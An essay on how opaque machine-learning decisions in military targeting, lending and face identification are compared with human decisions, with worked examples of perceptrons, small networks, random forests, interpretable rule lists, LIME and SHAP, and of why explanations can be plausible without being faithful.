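# The opacity of machine-learning decisions in targeting, finance and identification, compared with the opacity of human judgement

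## What it means for a decision to be opaque

A decision is opaque to a person when that person has difficulty finding out what caused it. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) recounts that Paul Humphreys introduced the idea to philosophy in work on computer simulation. Philosophers now also apply it to machine learning. Machine-learning programs can help armed forces pick targets, banks grant credit and police identify faces. People made all of these decisions before such programs existed, and they still make many of them. They usually give reasons when asked, but any comparison between people and programs depends on whether those reasons were the real causes of the decisions.

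In targeting, an intelligence analyst reads a man's phone records, movements and contacts, concludes that he belongs to an enemy group, and writes a paragraph nominating him as a target. A program calculates a number from the same records, and the man's name goes on a list if the number exceeds a cut-off set by commanders. In a bank, a loan officer reads an application and turns it down. A program calculates the applicant's risk of default from the same form and refuses anyone above a certain risk. A detective with a frame from a shop's security camera looks through a folder of police photographs and picks out one man. Face-recognition software converts the frame and each photograph into long lists of numbers, and reports a match if the frame's list is close enough to that of a photograph.

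The number in each case is the score, and the cut-off is the threshold. The score is hard to explain, but whoever chose the threshold can normally explain why, for example by saying how many defaults a lender will tolerate or how many false matches a police force will accept.

### Learned models

In ordinary software, a person writes the rules, such as one that makes a bank refuse anyone whose income is below a certain sum. In a learned model, a person writes only the general form of a calculation, and training sets the numbers in it, called parameters. Typically, a separate program runs the calculation on past examples, measures how far the outputs are from the right answers, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the gap, repeating this many times.

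The perceptron, a design from 1958, is about the simplest case. Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, describes it as a unit that outputs one if a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold and zero if it does not. With three inputs, it outputs one when

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ > t

where the x's are the inputs, the w's are the parameters and t is the threshold. Suppose a lender's perceptron takes three yes-or-no facts (a steady job, some savings, a missed payment in the past year), that training has set the parameters to 2, 1 and −3, and that the threshold is 1. An applicant to whom all three facts apply scores 2 + 1 − 3 = 0, and the bank refuses her. Without the missed payment she would have scored 3 and got the loan. Anyone with a pencil can follow this from input to output, which makes it an interpretable model.

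A neural network joins many such units in layers. *Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) gives the usual description, in which a network has an input layer, an output layer and one or more hidden layers between them, and is called "deep" if it has more than one hidden layer. Each unit still does simple arithmetic on the numbers it receives, but today's large networks have billions of parameters, and no single parameter stands for anything like "missed payment".

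A language model is a deep network that developers train on text to predict the next word or piece of a word. It produces an answer by repeatedly making that prediction and adding the result to the text so far. Developers usually then train it further to follow instructions. Language models complicate the subject because their output can take the form of a reason. A credit score is only a number, but a language model that has recommended refusing a loan will also, if asked, produce a fluent paragraph about why.

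When a human expert explains why a solution works, listeners take the explanation as evidence that the expert understands the causes involved, as *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) points out. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) holds that the mechanism behind a language model's output is not a form of judgement at all, even where readers could not tell the output from a person's. That philosophical claim is contested, but even if it is wrong, the fluency of an explanation is not evidence of what caused a decision.

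### Basis, stated reason, justifying reason

The "reason" for a decision can mean the explanation given for it, its cause, or a fact that would justify it. These often coincide, but they can differ. Suppose a loan officer turns down a woman who runs a small bakery. When she asks why, he writes that she has been trading for less than two years, and he believes that this was his reason. But he approved several equally young businesses that month, and he actually refused her because her address is in a district he associates with bad debts. Her accounts, further down the file, show that she could not cover the repayments, which would have been a good reason to refuse her, but he never noticed this.

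A bank refused a baker a loan because of her address. The address was the basis of the decision, meaning the factor that caused it. The loan officer told her, sincerely, that the reason was her short trading history, which was the stated reason. Her weak accounts were a justifying reason, because they made refusal right whether or not they influenced the decision. The baker still does not know why she was refused, even though the bank reached the correct result and the officer was sincere.

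The same could happen with a learned model. Its parameters might give great weight to the postcode, while a separate explanation tool might cite the trading history in the letter to the applicant. The accounts might not be among the model's inputs.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) similarly distinguishes normative reasons, which favour an action, from motivating reasons, which someone acts on, and explanatory reasons, which explain the action. In its example, a corrupt finance minister introduces a sugar tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The tax will also reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason for it but not her motivating reason. If she told parliament that she had acted for the children's health, she would be giving a justifying reason that was not the basis of her decision. The entry also notes that someone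 can believe she has two reasons for an action and act on only one, so even an honest and complete list of considerations may not show which one she acted on. "Basis" here is closest to the explanatory reason, because it includes causes that the decision-maker would never offer as a reason, such as the officer's association of a district with bad debts.

When the baker asks why, she may want a cause or a justification. Müller thinks that people in her position want a justification as well as causes, and that worry about opacity grows out of the human practice of justifying decisions. Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, emphasizes causes, because someone who knows what caused a refusal can predict the next one and do something about it. The two demands are compatible but not interchangeable. Knowing the cause of a refusal can rule out discrimination, but a good justification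 cannot, because a bank can often find a good reason for a refusal that it made on a forbidden ground.

A true answer may still fail to explain a decision. Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, consider a bank that tells an applicant only that the algorithm produced a "no". They grant that this may be a reason why the application failed, but compare it to telling a child "because I said so".

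### Faithful and plausible

A stated reason for a decision is faithful if it matches the actual basis for the decision, and plausible if it convinces people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complain that researchers who build explanation tools often conflate the two, and they show how easily an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. A developer can train a text generator on explanations written by people and attach it to a model. The generator will produce convincing explanations of the model's outputs, but nothing guarantees that they describe how the model reached those outputs.

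Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of the prediction. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge relies on a wrong account of the model and has no reason to suspect it. They think this may be the worst case, because a plainly bad explanation would at least have made the judge wary.

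People also cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading and rating it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation, so their ratings measure only plausibility. The companion paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), defines plausibility as independent of whether the model was correct or the explanation faithful. The argument also applies to human decisions. A supervisor who finds the loan officer's letter convincing has learned that two years' trading sounds like a sensible requirement, but not whether the officer applied it.

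Faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation short enough to use leaves things out, and Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no method will ever be strictly faithful for every input. They prefer to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given task or kind of case. Besold and Uckelman also accept imperfect explanations, but they start from what the listener needs: a practical explanation must be relevant to the question and help the listener act in a more informed way, but it need only approximate the truth. This is reasonable for a customer who wants to know what to fix before she applies again, but much less so for a court that has to establish whether a bank broke the law.

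### Where opacity comes from

Jenna Burrell's 2016 paper on machine learning, which most later writers take as their starting point, identifies three sources of opacity. The first is secrecy, where a company or state knows how its system works but does not disclose it. The second is lack of technical skill, since a person may have the code and be unable to read it. The third is complexity, the mismatch between calculations over a very large number of variables and the kind of reasoning people can follow.

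These sources of opacity need different remedies. A court order can end secrecy, and an expert witness can make up for a judge's lack of training, but neither does much about complexity. Müller calls opacity "shallow" when the institution could lift it if it chose to, "standard" when the system's own analysts cannot see into it, and "deep" when they could not possibly find out what the system might do. An applicant who hears only that "the system has decided" cannot tell which kind she faces, and a bank with a simple scoring formula may benefit from letting her think that nobody knows how the decision was made.

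Creel leaves secrecy and lack of skill aside and asks what remains opaque to competent people with full access. She distinguishes three levels at which they might understand a program:

- Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rule that takes inputs to outputs.
- Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries that rule out.
- Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on one occasion, with a particular machine and particular data.

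Her examples come mostly from science. Cosmologists found unnoticed coding errors when they compared two standard software packages for the same model, which was a failure of structural transparency. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of balloon-borne telescopes, and researchers can detect the damage only if they know what happened in that particular run. She puts the scores that courts use to predict reoffending at this same level of the particular run. If those scores draw on arrest records from a place where police arrest one group more readily than another, studying the code will not reveal the skew.

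Creel's main claim is that one kind of transparency does not guarantee the others, and neural networks are an example. An engineer who has the input and the parameters could in principle trace every unit's response to a new photograph and arrive at the same classification as the network. She would still not know why the network classified the photograph correctly, or how much each unit contributed. She may understand the training procedure very well without understanding what it produced. In a case that rests on a face match, the defence might therefore obtain the exact photograph, the software version, the database and the score, and still not know why the software scored the two faces as similar.

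The same levels loosely fit a human examiner. One can ask what rule he follows, how his brain carries it out, and what he looked at when making a particular decision, but nobody asks the second question. Vaassen remarks that reports on job applications mention unconvincing references or a lack of experience, not the activity of the committee members' neurons. He is discussing a 2019 argument by John Zerilli and colleagues that people who demand more of machines than of humans apply a double standard.

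### Opaque to whom

A system is opaque only relative to a person. Carlos Zednik's *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) takes this idea from Humphreys, who called a system opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its elements that are relevant to knowledge. Read strictly, this definition makes almost every program opaque to almost everyone, because it requires knowing all of those elements. Vaassen gives a more usable definition, in which a system is opaque to someone to the extent that they are not in a position to grasp the causal explanations of its outcomes.

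A face match can be opaque in different ways to the officer, the developer, the court and the defendant. The officer sees a score and two photographs, and needs to know when the software is likely to be wrong. The developer has the parameters and training data and can run tests the officer cannot, but may not know that the image came from a poorly lit shop. The court has what the parties disclose, and must decide whether the match is good evidence against this defendant. The defendant may not know that software was used at all. Secrecy and lack of skill limit the defendant most and the developer least, while complexity limits all four. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) likewise describes deep networks as opaque to users, regulators and designers, though not all in the same way or for the same purpose. For the officer, opacity is also a practical problem. *Practical Judgment,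 Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) notes that, apart from the ethics of using it, a system is harder to use well when users cannot predict its behaviour.

A person who makes a decision also has their own view of why they made it. The analyst who nominated the man for a strike seems better placed than anyone to know why she did it, but only experiments can settle whether she is.

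### Five questions

How much an outsider can learn about a decision depends on several factors that vary independently. The same five questions cover these factors for both people and models.

The operator of a machine-learning model can record the process behind a decision by storing the input, the parameters and every number calculated in producing the output. The stored parameters must be those in use when the decision was made because, as Müller notes, these systems often keep changing as new data and feedback come in. A person's files, messages and minutes show what she read and wrote, but they don't record the mental process in between.

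A decision passes the counterfactual test if someone can run it again with one input changed. The test follows from Vaassen's account of causes, in which an applicant's references help to explain a result if better references, with everything else in the application held fixed, would have changed it. An engineer can run this test on a copy of a model thousands of times. A loan officer remembers the first file, so investigators usually have to send matched applications to different officers, and they learn more about officers in general than about the one who refused the baker.

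Most adults can state reasons for their decisions, and so can a language model, in the sense that it outputs sentences of the right form. A credit-scoring model outputs a number, so any reasons must come from a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the decision.

The stated reasons for a decision may not be the ones that produced it. A statement alone can't settle this, so the evidence has to come from the record and from rerunning the decision. Besold and Uckelman mention in passing that many people are good at rationalising their decisions afterwards, so the question is as serious for the loan officer as for the software.

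Stating a reason can constrain a person's later decisions. If a loan officer writes that two years' trading is the minimum, the next applicant can hold him to that rule and his manager can check his decisions against it. This can work even if the reason did not reflect how he actually decided, because he may now have to follow it. An explanation attached to a credit model does not affect later scores, because the model's parameters stay the same unless somebody changes them. A language model's stated reason can influence the rest of that conversation, because the model generates later words from text that includes it. It does not affect the next applicant's case unless someone carries it over.

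## Why a learned model holds no readable reason for its decision

Training changes a model's parameters to reduce its errors on past cases, without recording a rule or a reason. The lender's perceptron is small enough to show this. Its parameters were 2 for a steady job, 1 for savings and −3 for a missed payment, with a threshold of 1. Suppose training continues with the past case of a man who had a steady job, savings and a missed payment, and who repaid his loan in full. The perceptron scores him 0 and wrongly refuses him. The usual correction adds a small amount, say 0.5, to the parameter of every input that was present. The parameters become 2.5, 1.5 and −2.5, so the man now scores 1.5 and gets the loan.

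A person learning from this case would have to decide what it taught her, perhaps that a missed payment matters less than she had thought, or that savings matter more. The correction moves all three parameters by the same amount because all three facts were true of the man. After many thousands of corrections, each parameter is the sum of adjustments made for different cases, with no record of what any of them was for. Training a deep network is similar, except that the program calculates how a slight change to each parameter would affect the error, then shifts each one in the direction that reduces it.

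Designers normally choose the general form of the calculation, the inputs and the possible answers, as Scantamburlo, Charlesworth and Cristianini (2018) explain in *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences*. Training supplies the rest from whatever correlations the data contain. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) mentions a neural network for reading X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in some of the images. The word indicated the type of X-ray machine, not a medical finding. Presumably it helped to reduce errors on the training images, which is all that training requires.

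### A network small enough to work by hand

Suppose a bank uses a small network to flag suspicious card payments. It has two inputs. The first, x₁, is 1 if the customer has told the bank that she is travelling abroad, and 0 if she has not. The second, x₂, is 1 if someone is using the card abroad, and 0 if the payment is at home. The network has two hidden units:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

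Each unit subtracts one input from the other and outputs the result, or zero if the result is negative. The bank flags the payment if the score, h₁ + h₂, exceeds 0.5. There are only four possible cases.

| Travel notice (x₁) | Card used abroad (x₂) | h₁ | h₂ | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No flag |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Flag |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Flag |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No flag |

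A customer whose payment the bank has flagged might ask whether her travel notice counted against her. If the card was used at home, it did, because the notice raised the score from 0 to 1. If the card was used abroad, the notice would have lowered the score from 1 to 0 and cleared the payment. The notice changes the result in both situations, but its average effect is zero. It is therefore not true of this network that a travel notice makes a payment more suspicious, or that it makes a payment less suspicious, without also saying where the card was used.

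A reader who checks every case in the table can work out a better reason: the bank flags a payment when the notice and the location disagree. This reason is accurate and even sensible, but the network itself contains only six parameters, each 1 or −1, and a threshold.

The hidden units are necessary here. A single perceptron would need w₁ > t and w₂ > t to flag the two middle rows, and t ≥ 0 to leave the first row unflagged. Then w₁ + w₂ would exceed 2t, which is at least t, so the perceptron would wrongly flag the last row as well. A model that can respond to disagreement between inputs therefore has to combine them in a way that can't be read as giving each input a fixed weight for or against flagging.

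### From two inputs to thousands

Checking every case soon becomes impractical. Each extra yes-or-no input doubles the number of rows, so a table for 34 inputs would have about 17 billion rows.

One might hope to read the hidden units instead. In the card network this works, since h₁ is positive only when the customer has given notice and the card is still at home. But a different network gives the same four scores:

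h₁ = x₁ + x₂

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

score = h₁ − 2h₂

Here h₁ responds to either fact and h₂ only to both together. Neither unit represents disagreement between the two facts, which the network computes only by combining the units. If the bank added a second output, to offer travel insurance to customers who have given notice and are already abroad, that output could also use h₂, and the unit would serve two unrelated decisions. In large networks, a feature that a person would recognise, such as a late payment or the shape of an ear, is often spread over many units, and a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. Later layers then combine these mixtures again.

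A model made of readable parts becomes unreadable when it has too many of them. In May 2017 Durham Constabulary, a police force in north-east England, launched the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), which it had developed with Cambridge University to help officers decide what to do with people they had arrested. HART predicted whether a person would commit a serious offence, a lesser offence or no offence in the next two years. It was a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. A decision tree is a series of simple questions, such as whether the person is under 25 or has a previous violent offence, where each answer leads to another question or to a prediction.

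Anyone can follow a small decision tree, but HART, as Scantamburlo and colleagues describe it, had 509 trees, each with one vote. They were built from 34 inputs and the records of 104,000 custody decisions, and together they contained nearly 4.5 million decision points, or about 8,800 per tree. One person's case follows only one path down each tree, but if a typical path had a dozen questions, a full account of his forecast would still contain about 6,000 questions and answers.

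Two of the 34 inputs came from the person's home postcode, which worried critics because police already watch some areas more closely than others. HART's developers replied that a random forest bases its forecast on the combination of inputs, so no single input could determine it. This offers some protection against crude bias, but the postcode could still change the result when the trees' vote was close. Because the inputs are combined, nobody could tell from reading the trees how much the postcode had contributed to a particular forecast.

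### Equally accurate models with different bases

Suppose that the people in a lender's records who have missed payments are almost exactly the people who live in one district. A model that relies on the address and a model that relies on missed payments will then make almost the same predictions on those records, and almost the same errors. Training rewards low error, so it gives no reason to prefer either model. But if a baker who lives in the district and has always paid on time applies for a loan, the first model will refuse her and the second will accept her.

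Rudin uses the term Rashomon set for all the models whose accuracy on a dataset is within a chosen margin of the best. She suspects the set is often large, because quite different types of model often perform about equally well on the same data. When it is large, a small change to the data or the training method may produce a completely different model that is just as accurate. Even presenting the same examples in a different order can change the final model substantially, according to *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*.

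Good test results therefore reveal little about what a model bases its decisions on. If the bank uses the first model, it refuses the baker because of her address. It may have that model, rather than an equally accurate one that does not rely on addresses, because of the order in which a program read some old files. That order would help explain the refusal, but the bank could not offer it to her as a justification.

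### When the model changes

Institutions retrain their models because the training data go out of date as customers and record-keeping software change. In *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, the philosopher Joshua Hatherley describes one result, which he calls update opacity. The retrained model gives a different output for the same input, and even experts who inspect it cannot say why. Two hospitals that retrain copies of one model on their own patients' data may also get different diagnoses for identical symptoms.

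Updating a model can make an earlier explanation a poor guide to its later decisions. Suppose a bank tells the baker in March that it would have accepted her with two years' trading, then retrains its model in May. She applies again in June, having completed the two years, and the bank refuses her. The March explanation may still be true of the March decision, and the bank can check this if it kept the old parameters, but the baker waited to meet a condition that was no longer enough.

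Retraining is only one way this can happen. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) also includes changes to thresholds, data preparation and other software that the model depends on. Sometimes nobody has recorded the change. In other cases the record is buried in technical documents, held by another department, or too hard for the user to understand in the time available. An institution could remove much of this opacity if it chose to, whereas it cannot simply choose to make the model's parameters readable.

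The European Union's AI Act addresses part of the problem by requiring a new assessment of systems it classes as high-risk after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. Ferrario and Hatherley point out that many permitted changes do not meet this definition but can still alter how much a user should rely on the output. They propose telling users about a change only when it passes a set threshold of importance, because users would soon stop reading notices about every adjustment.

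A rise in overall accuracy can hide such changes. For example, an old version might be right on 900 of 1,000 test cases and a new version on 930, including only 850 of the original 900. The new version then gets 50 cases wrong that the old one got right. A loan officer who had learned to trust the model on cases of that kind will be misled, at least for a while. Developers can measure the problem with a compatibility score, the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version keeps, which here is 850/900, or about 94%. They can also train for a higher score, but this tends to reduce the gain in accuracy.

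### What is not hidden

An engineer with full access to a model can log, repeat and alter every calculation, however hard the model is to read, though repeating one exactly also requires fixing any random choices in the program. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, argues that for some networks a complete, faithful and intelligible account of a decision is impossible even in principle, but accepts that any such system is formally a "mathematical glass box", made up of separate steps that a computer can carry out. These claims are compatible because a log can be complete and faithful without being intelligible. A person can understand the few lines that record one decision by the card network, but not the billions of multiplications that record one by a large neural network.

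The counterfactual test works even on an unreadable model. Durham's engineers could have rerun one man's case in HART with a different postcode and counted how many of the 509 votes changed, without reading any of the trees. A negative result is harder to interpret. If his age and his record were each enough to produce a high-risk forecast, changing only one would not change the forecast, and a careless tester might conclude that neither mattered. Explanation tools automate tests of this kind, while some researchers instead trace the signals inside a network.

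People can also explain the choices they make about a model. HART's developers decided, with senior officers, that it was worse to underestimate a dangerous person than to overestimate a harmless one, and they weighted the errors so that the model made about two overestimates for every underestimate. A member of the public could understand that policy and object to it.

### The case for models that people can read

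If the opacity comes from the type of model, an institution could use a different type, and Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions it usually should. For structured data, at least, she calls it a myth that a more complex model will be more accurate, though most of her opponents assume it will. Structured data here means tables in which each column is a meaningful quantity, such as income or number of arrests.

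Her best-known example concerns COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use in decisions on bail and parole, and which draws on more than 130 factors. A program called CORELS, trained on data from Broward County in Florida, produced this model instead:

- If the person is aged 18 to 20 and male, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
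- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

This list was about as accurate as COMPAS on the Florida data. A judge can see at once that the list ignores the seriousness of the current charge, and can consider that separately. COMPAS ignores it too, but Rudin thinks many judges may not know this. COMPAS also requires someone to enter 130 factors, and if 1% of the entries contain a typing error, more than half of all forms will have at least one.

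The comparison is limited evidence about learned models, though, because experts designed COMPAS rather than training it with a standard machine-learning method. Rudin says its documentation suggests that people could understand the model if the company published it. The case shows that secrecy can be unnecessary and that a short list can predict rearrest as well as a long questionnaire, but it does not compare the list with a deep network.

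In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition in which entrants had to build an opaque model of loan default and then explain it. Rudin and her colleagues won a prize with an interpretable model instead, and she reports that the opaque models did no better. She expects such results more generally because, if a great many models are nearly as accurate as the best one (the Rashomon set), some of them are probably simple.

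Finding a simple one can be hard work. CORELS looks for the list of rules that minimises

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, a rule earns its place only by removing at least one percentage point of error. Checking every possible list would take impossibly long even for a small dataset. CORELS uses mathematical shortcuts to rule out most of them unchecked, and it found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute. Many organisations do not employ anyone who could build such a model, and a company that sells predictions has little reason to publish one that customers could copy onto an index card.

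### How much accuracy it costs

Later work on tables of data mostly supports Rudin, with some qualifications. Much of it concerns additive models, which calculate a score by adding together a separate curve for each input. A loan officer can look at the curve for income and see how much each level adds to the score. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) describes these models as competitive with neural networks on tables, especially small ones. It also notes that deep networks are generally not the strongest models for tables. Boosted trees, which add up many decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it, usually beat them. The strongest competitor to a readable credit model is therefore a large collection of decision trees, similar to HART.

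Readable models are sometimes slightly less accurate than opaque ones. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reports a comparison by Johansson and colleagues on 16 classification tasks from drug research, in which opaque combinations of models were slightly more accurate than single trees and rule lists. *XNNTab* (2025) presents a neural network designed to be interpretable, which beat the standard interpretable models on nearly all of its datasets. The simpler models evidently missed something in the data, but the result hardly favours opaque models, because the network that beat them is also meant to be interpretable.

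Choosing a readable model can also take trial and error. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 tables of real data. Some methods were consistently better at predicting a quantity. But there was no stable ranking for sorting cases into two classes, as a lender does when it predicts default, and the measurable features of a table could not be used to predict which method would do best, so a bank would have to try several. The study compared interpretable methods only with each other, not with boosted trees.

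Some models that count as interpretable are unreadable in practice. A purely additive model cannot reproduce the card network, for much the same reason that a perceptron cannot. Developers therefore often add terms for pairs of inputs, which they can draw as contour maps. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the maps common methods learn are so irregular that nobody can interpret them or check them against what experts know. His method restricts each map to one smooth hump. On six datasets, it was about as accurate as standard additive models without pair terms and nearly as accurate as those with them.

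For tabular data, then, a readable model usually loses little accuracy and sometimes none, but an institution can only find out by building one. Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law should forbid an opaque model whenever an interpretable one performs equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) puts the burden of proof on whoever deploys the model, and predicts that opaque models would then rarely be used for such decisions. Rudin's milder proposal would only require organisations to report how accurate an interpretable alternative is. Such a report would have been useful for HART, which was right on 63% of nearly 15,000 custody decisions from 2013. Scantamburlo and colleagues calculate that random guessing in the right proportions would have scored 41%, but neither figure shows whether four lines of rules would have done as well as HART's 4.5 million decision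 points.

Images and text are much harder to handle with short rules, because a single pixel means nothing by itself and most words depend on the words around them. Rudin points to a network by Chaofan Chen, Oscar Li and colleagues that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of its training images. It may classify a bird as a clay-colored sparrow because the head resembles one sparrow's head and the throat another's, and it computes its score as a weighted sum of those resemblances. It was about as accurate as the ordinary networks it was based on. But it also learned its measure of resemblance in training, and its reason for rating two throats as alike is as hard to read as the reasoning of an ordinary network. This is a serious gap when the resemblance itself is in dispute, as it is when police match a face.

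In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) accept that interpretable models are desirable where developers can build them, but think they are difficult to build for text and images. They add that in some cases an equally good simple model may not exist, a particular concern with the largest general-purpose models. A lender that scores a table of applicants can usually choose a model it can read, but if it uses a language model to assess applicants' letters, no readable model of comparable ability is available.

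## How reasons are obtained from a model and whether they are faithful

A bank that uses a language model to assess applicants' letters can look for the basis of a refusal by changing the input and seeing how the output changes, tracing the calculation inside the network, or asking the model for its reasons. Researchers have devised tests of whether the reasons these methods yield are faithful.

### Imitating the model around one case

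Changing the input requires no access to the model's parameters, so it works as well on a forest of decision trees as on a neural network. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a tool of this kind that explains a single output by building a simpler model that only has to match the original on similar cases.

To explain how a program classified a message, LIME makes thousands of copies of the message with random words missing and runs the model on each. It then fits a weighted sum of words to the outputs, giving more importance to copies that are closer to the original. The sum may contain only a few words, perhaps ten, and those words and their weights are the explanation. LIME looks for the imitation that minimises

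(squared gaps between the imitation and the model, weighted by closeness) + (a penalty for complexity)

For photographs, it greys out patches instead of removing words.

LIME can expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages in a discussion group about Christianity from messages in one about atheism, and it was right on 94% of messages not used in training. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those came from the atheism group. The classifier was right on only 57% of web pages about religion from other sources.

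To test whether LIME's explanations were faithful, the researchers trained classifiers that used at most ten words to judge any one book or DVD review, so they knew which words each judgement depended on. LIME's explanations recovered more than 90% of those words on average. A procedure that removed words one at a time did much worse on decision trees, because removing a single word often left the output unchanged. This is good evidence that LIME is faithful to simple models, but the models that most need explaining are more complex.

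They also tested the explanations on 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. They deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, then showed the students its predictions on other photographs. Before seeing the explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

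As Peters points out, LIME infers the basis of a model's decision from the outside, and the model never calculated the weighted sum that LIME reports. Babic and colleagues compare the method to laying a straight line against a curve. The line can match the curve at one point but not everywhere, so the weights that explain one applicant's refusal would not explain another's. They conclude that LIME rationalises a decision after the fact and cannot supply the reason that produced it. That conclusion is too strong for the newsgroup classifier, where the explanation led the researchers to a real fault, but it is a fair warning against treating the weights as a general rule. LIME also picks its altered copies at random, which makes its explanations somewhat uncertain, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that users should not overlook this uncertainty.

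The card network from the previous section shows how much the meaning of "close" can matter. It flagged a payment when the customer's travel notice and the card's location disagreed. If a customer has given notice and is using her card abroad, the payment is not flagged. When LIME counts only the nearest cases, in which one fact changes and the other stays the same, it gives each fact a weight of about −1. That is correct for her, since each fact keeps the score down. When LIME is set to count all four possible cases equally, both weights are 0, although the network and the payment are the same.

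### Dividing up the score

Shapley values come from a part of game theory that deals with sharing joint costs and gains. Babic and colleagues illustrate them with a taxi fare. If Alice books the taxi, it costs $10, and adding Bob costs another $10. If Bob books it, it costs $15, and adding Alice costs another $5. Alice's Shapley value is the average of what she adds in the two orders, ($10 + $5)/2 = $7.50, and Bob's is ($10 + $15)/2 = $12.50, which together cover the full $20 fare.

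Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat a model's inputs as the passengers and its output as the fare. Their method, SHAP, starts from a base value, which is the output to expect when none of the inputs is known. It then adds the inputs one at a time and averages the effect of each over every possible order. They show that no other way of adding up contributions satisfies three conditions at once:

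- The contributions and the base value sum exactly to the output.
- An input that is missing gets no contribution.
- If a model changes so that an input has a larger effect whatever the other inputs are, its contribution does not fall.

These are sensible conditions, but they do not guarantee an answer to the question a customer is likely to ask. Take the same payment again, with notice given and the card abroad, and let the baseline be a customer who has given no notice and is using her card at home. Writing f for the score, with the notice first and the location second, the Shapley value of the notice is

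½ × [f(1,0) − f(0,0)] + ½ × [f(1,1) − f(0,1)] = ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (0 − 1) = 0

The sum for the location is the same, so both SHAP values are 0. Yet the bank would have flagged the payment if she had changed either fact on its own, by giving no notice or by using the card at home.

The arithmetic is correct. Shapley values divide up the difference between the output and the baseline output, and here both are 0, so there is nothing to divide. A different baseline would give different values. It is a mistake to read a value of zero as meaning that the input made no difference, but researchers have done so. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of cancer trials which concluded that entry criteria with Shapley values close to zero had no effect on a measure of patients' survival.

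### How far such scores can mislead

Bilodeau and colleagues show that the problem is general. Their theorem covers every method that meets two conditions. First, the contributions must sum to the difference between the model's output and the baseline output. Second, when a model adds up separate effects, each input must get the value it would get alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients both meet these conditions. Integrated Gradients adds up a network's sensitivity to each input along a path from the baseline to the actual case.

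Suppose a loan applicant wants to know whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower her score. Take any behaviour of the model near her present income, rising or falling, and any contribution for income that one cares to name. If the type of model is flexible enough, as neural networks usually are, there is a model with exactly that behaviour and exactly that contribution. The contribution depends partly on how the model treats baseline cases that may be very different from hers, and the model's behaviour there can vary without affecting anything near her. Someone who knows only the contribution therefore cannot tell a model in which more income helps from one in which it hurts. Formally, for any test that relies on the contribution alone,

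(share of true effects it detects) + (share of non-effects it correctly clears) ≤ 1

where each share is for the least favourable model. Tossing a coin also achieves a total of 1.

Because a theorem about the worst-case model might matter little for the models that institutions train, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. Five contained tabular data, including one on credit approvals, and three contained images. They tested whether explanation methods could show if raising or lowering an input would increase the output, and if small changes to the input mattered at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost all the tests. LIME and some other methods that use only nearby cases sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on the images.

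Running the model many times with changed inputs did work. For a model whose output cannot change too steeply, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect a response to small changes in ten inputs more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. That many runs are easy to do with a credit model, but the number needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that may act together.

These tools have done better in more recent tests. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) examined decision models, including one for sorting emergency patients. It deleted the inputs that each explanation ranked highest and measured how far the output moved. LIME and a common version of SHAP consistently outperformed both random rankings and the method of removing inputs one at a time. This is compatible with the theorem, because an explanation can correctly identify a group of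 inputs that matter together and still be wrong about what would happen if one of them rose slightly.

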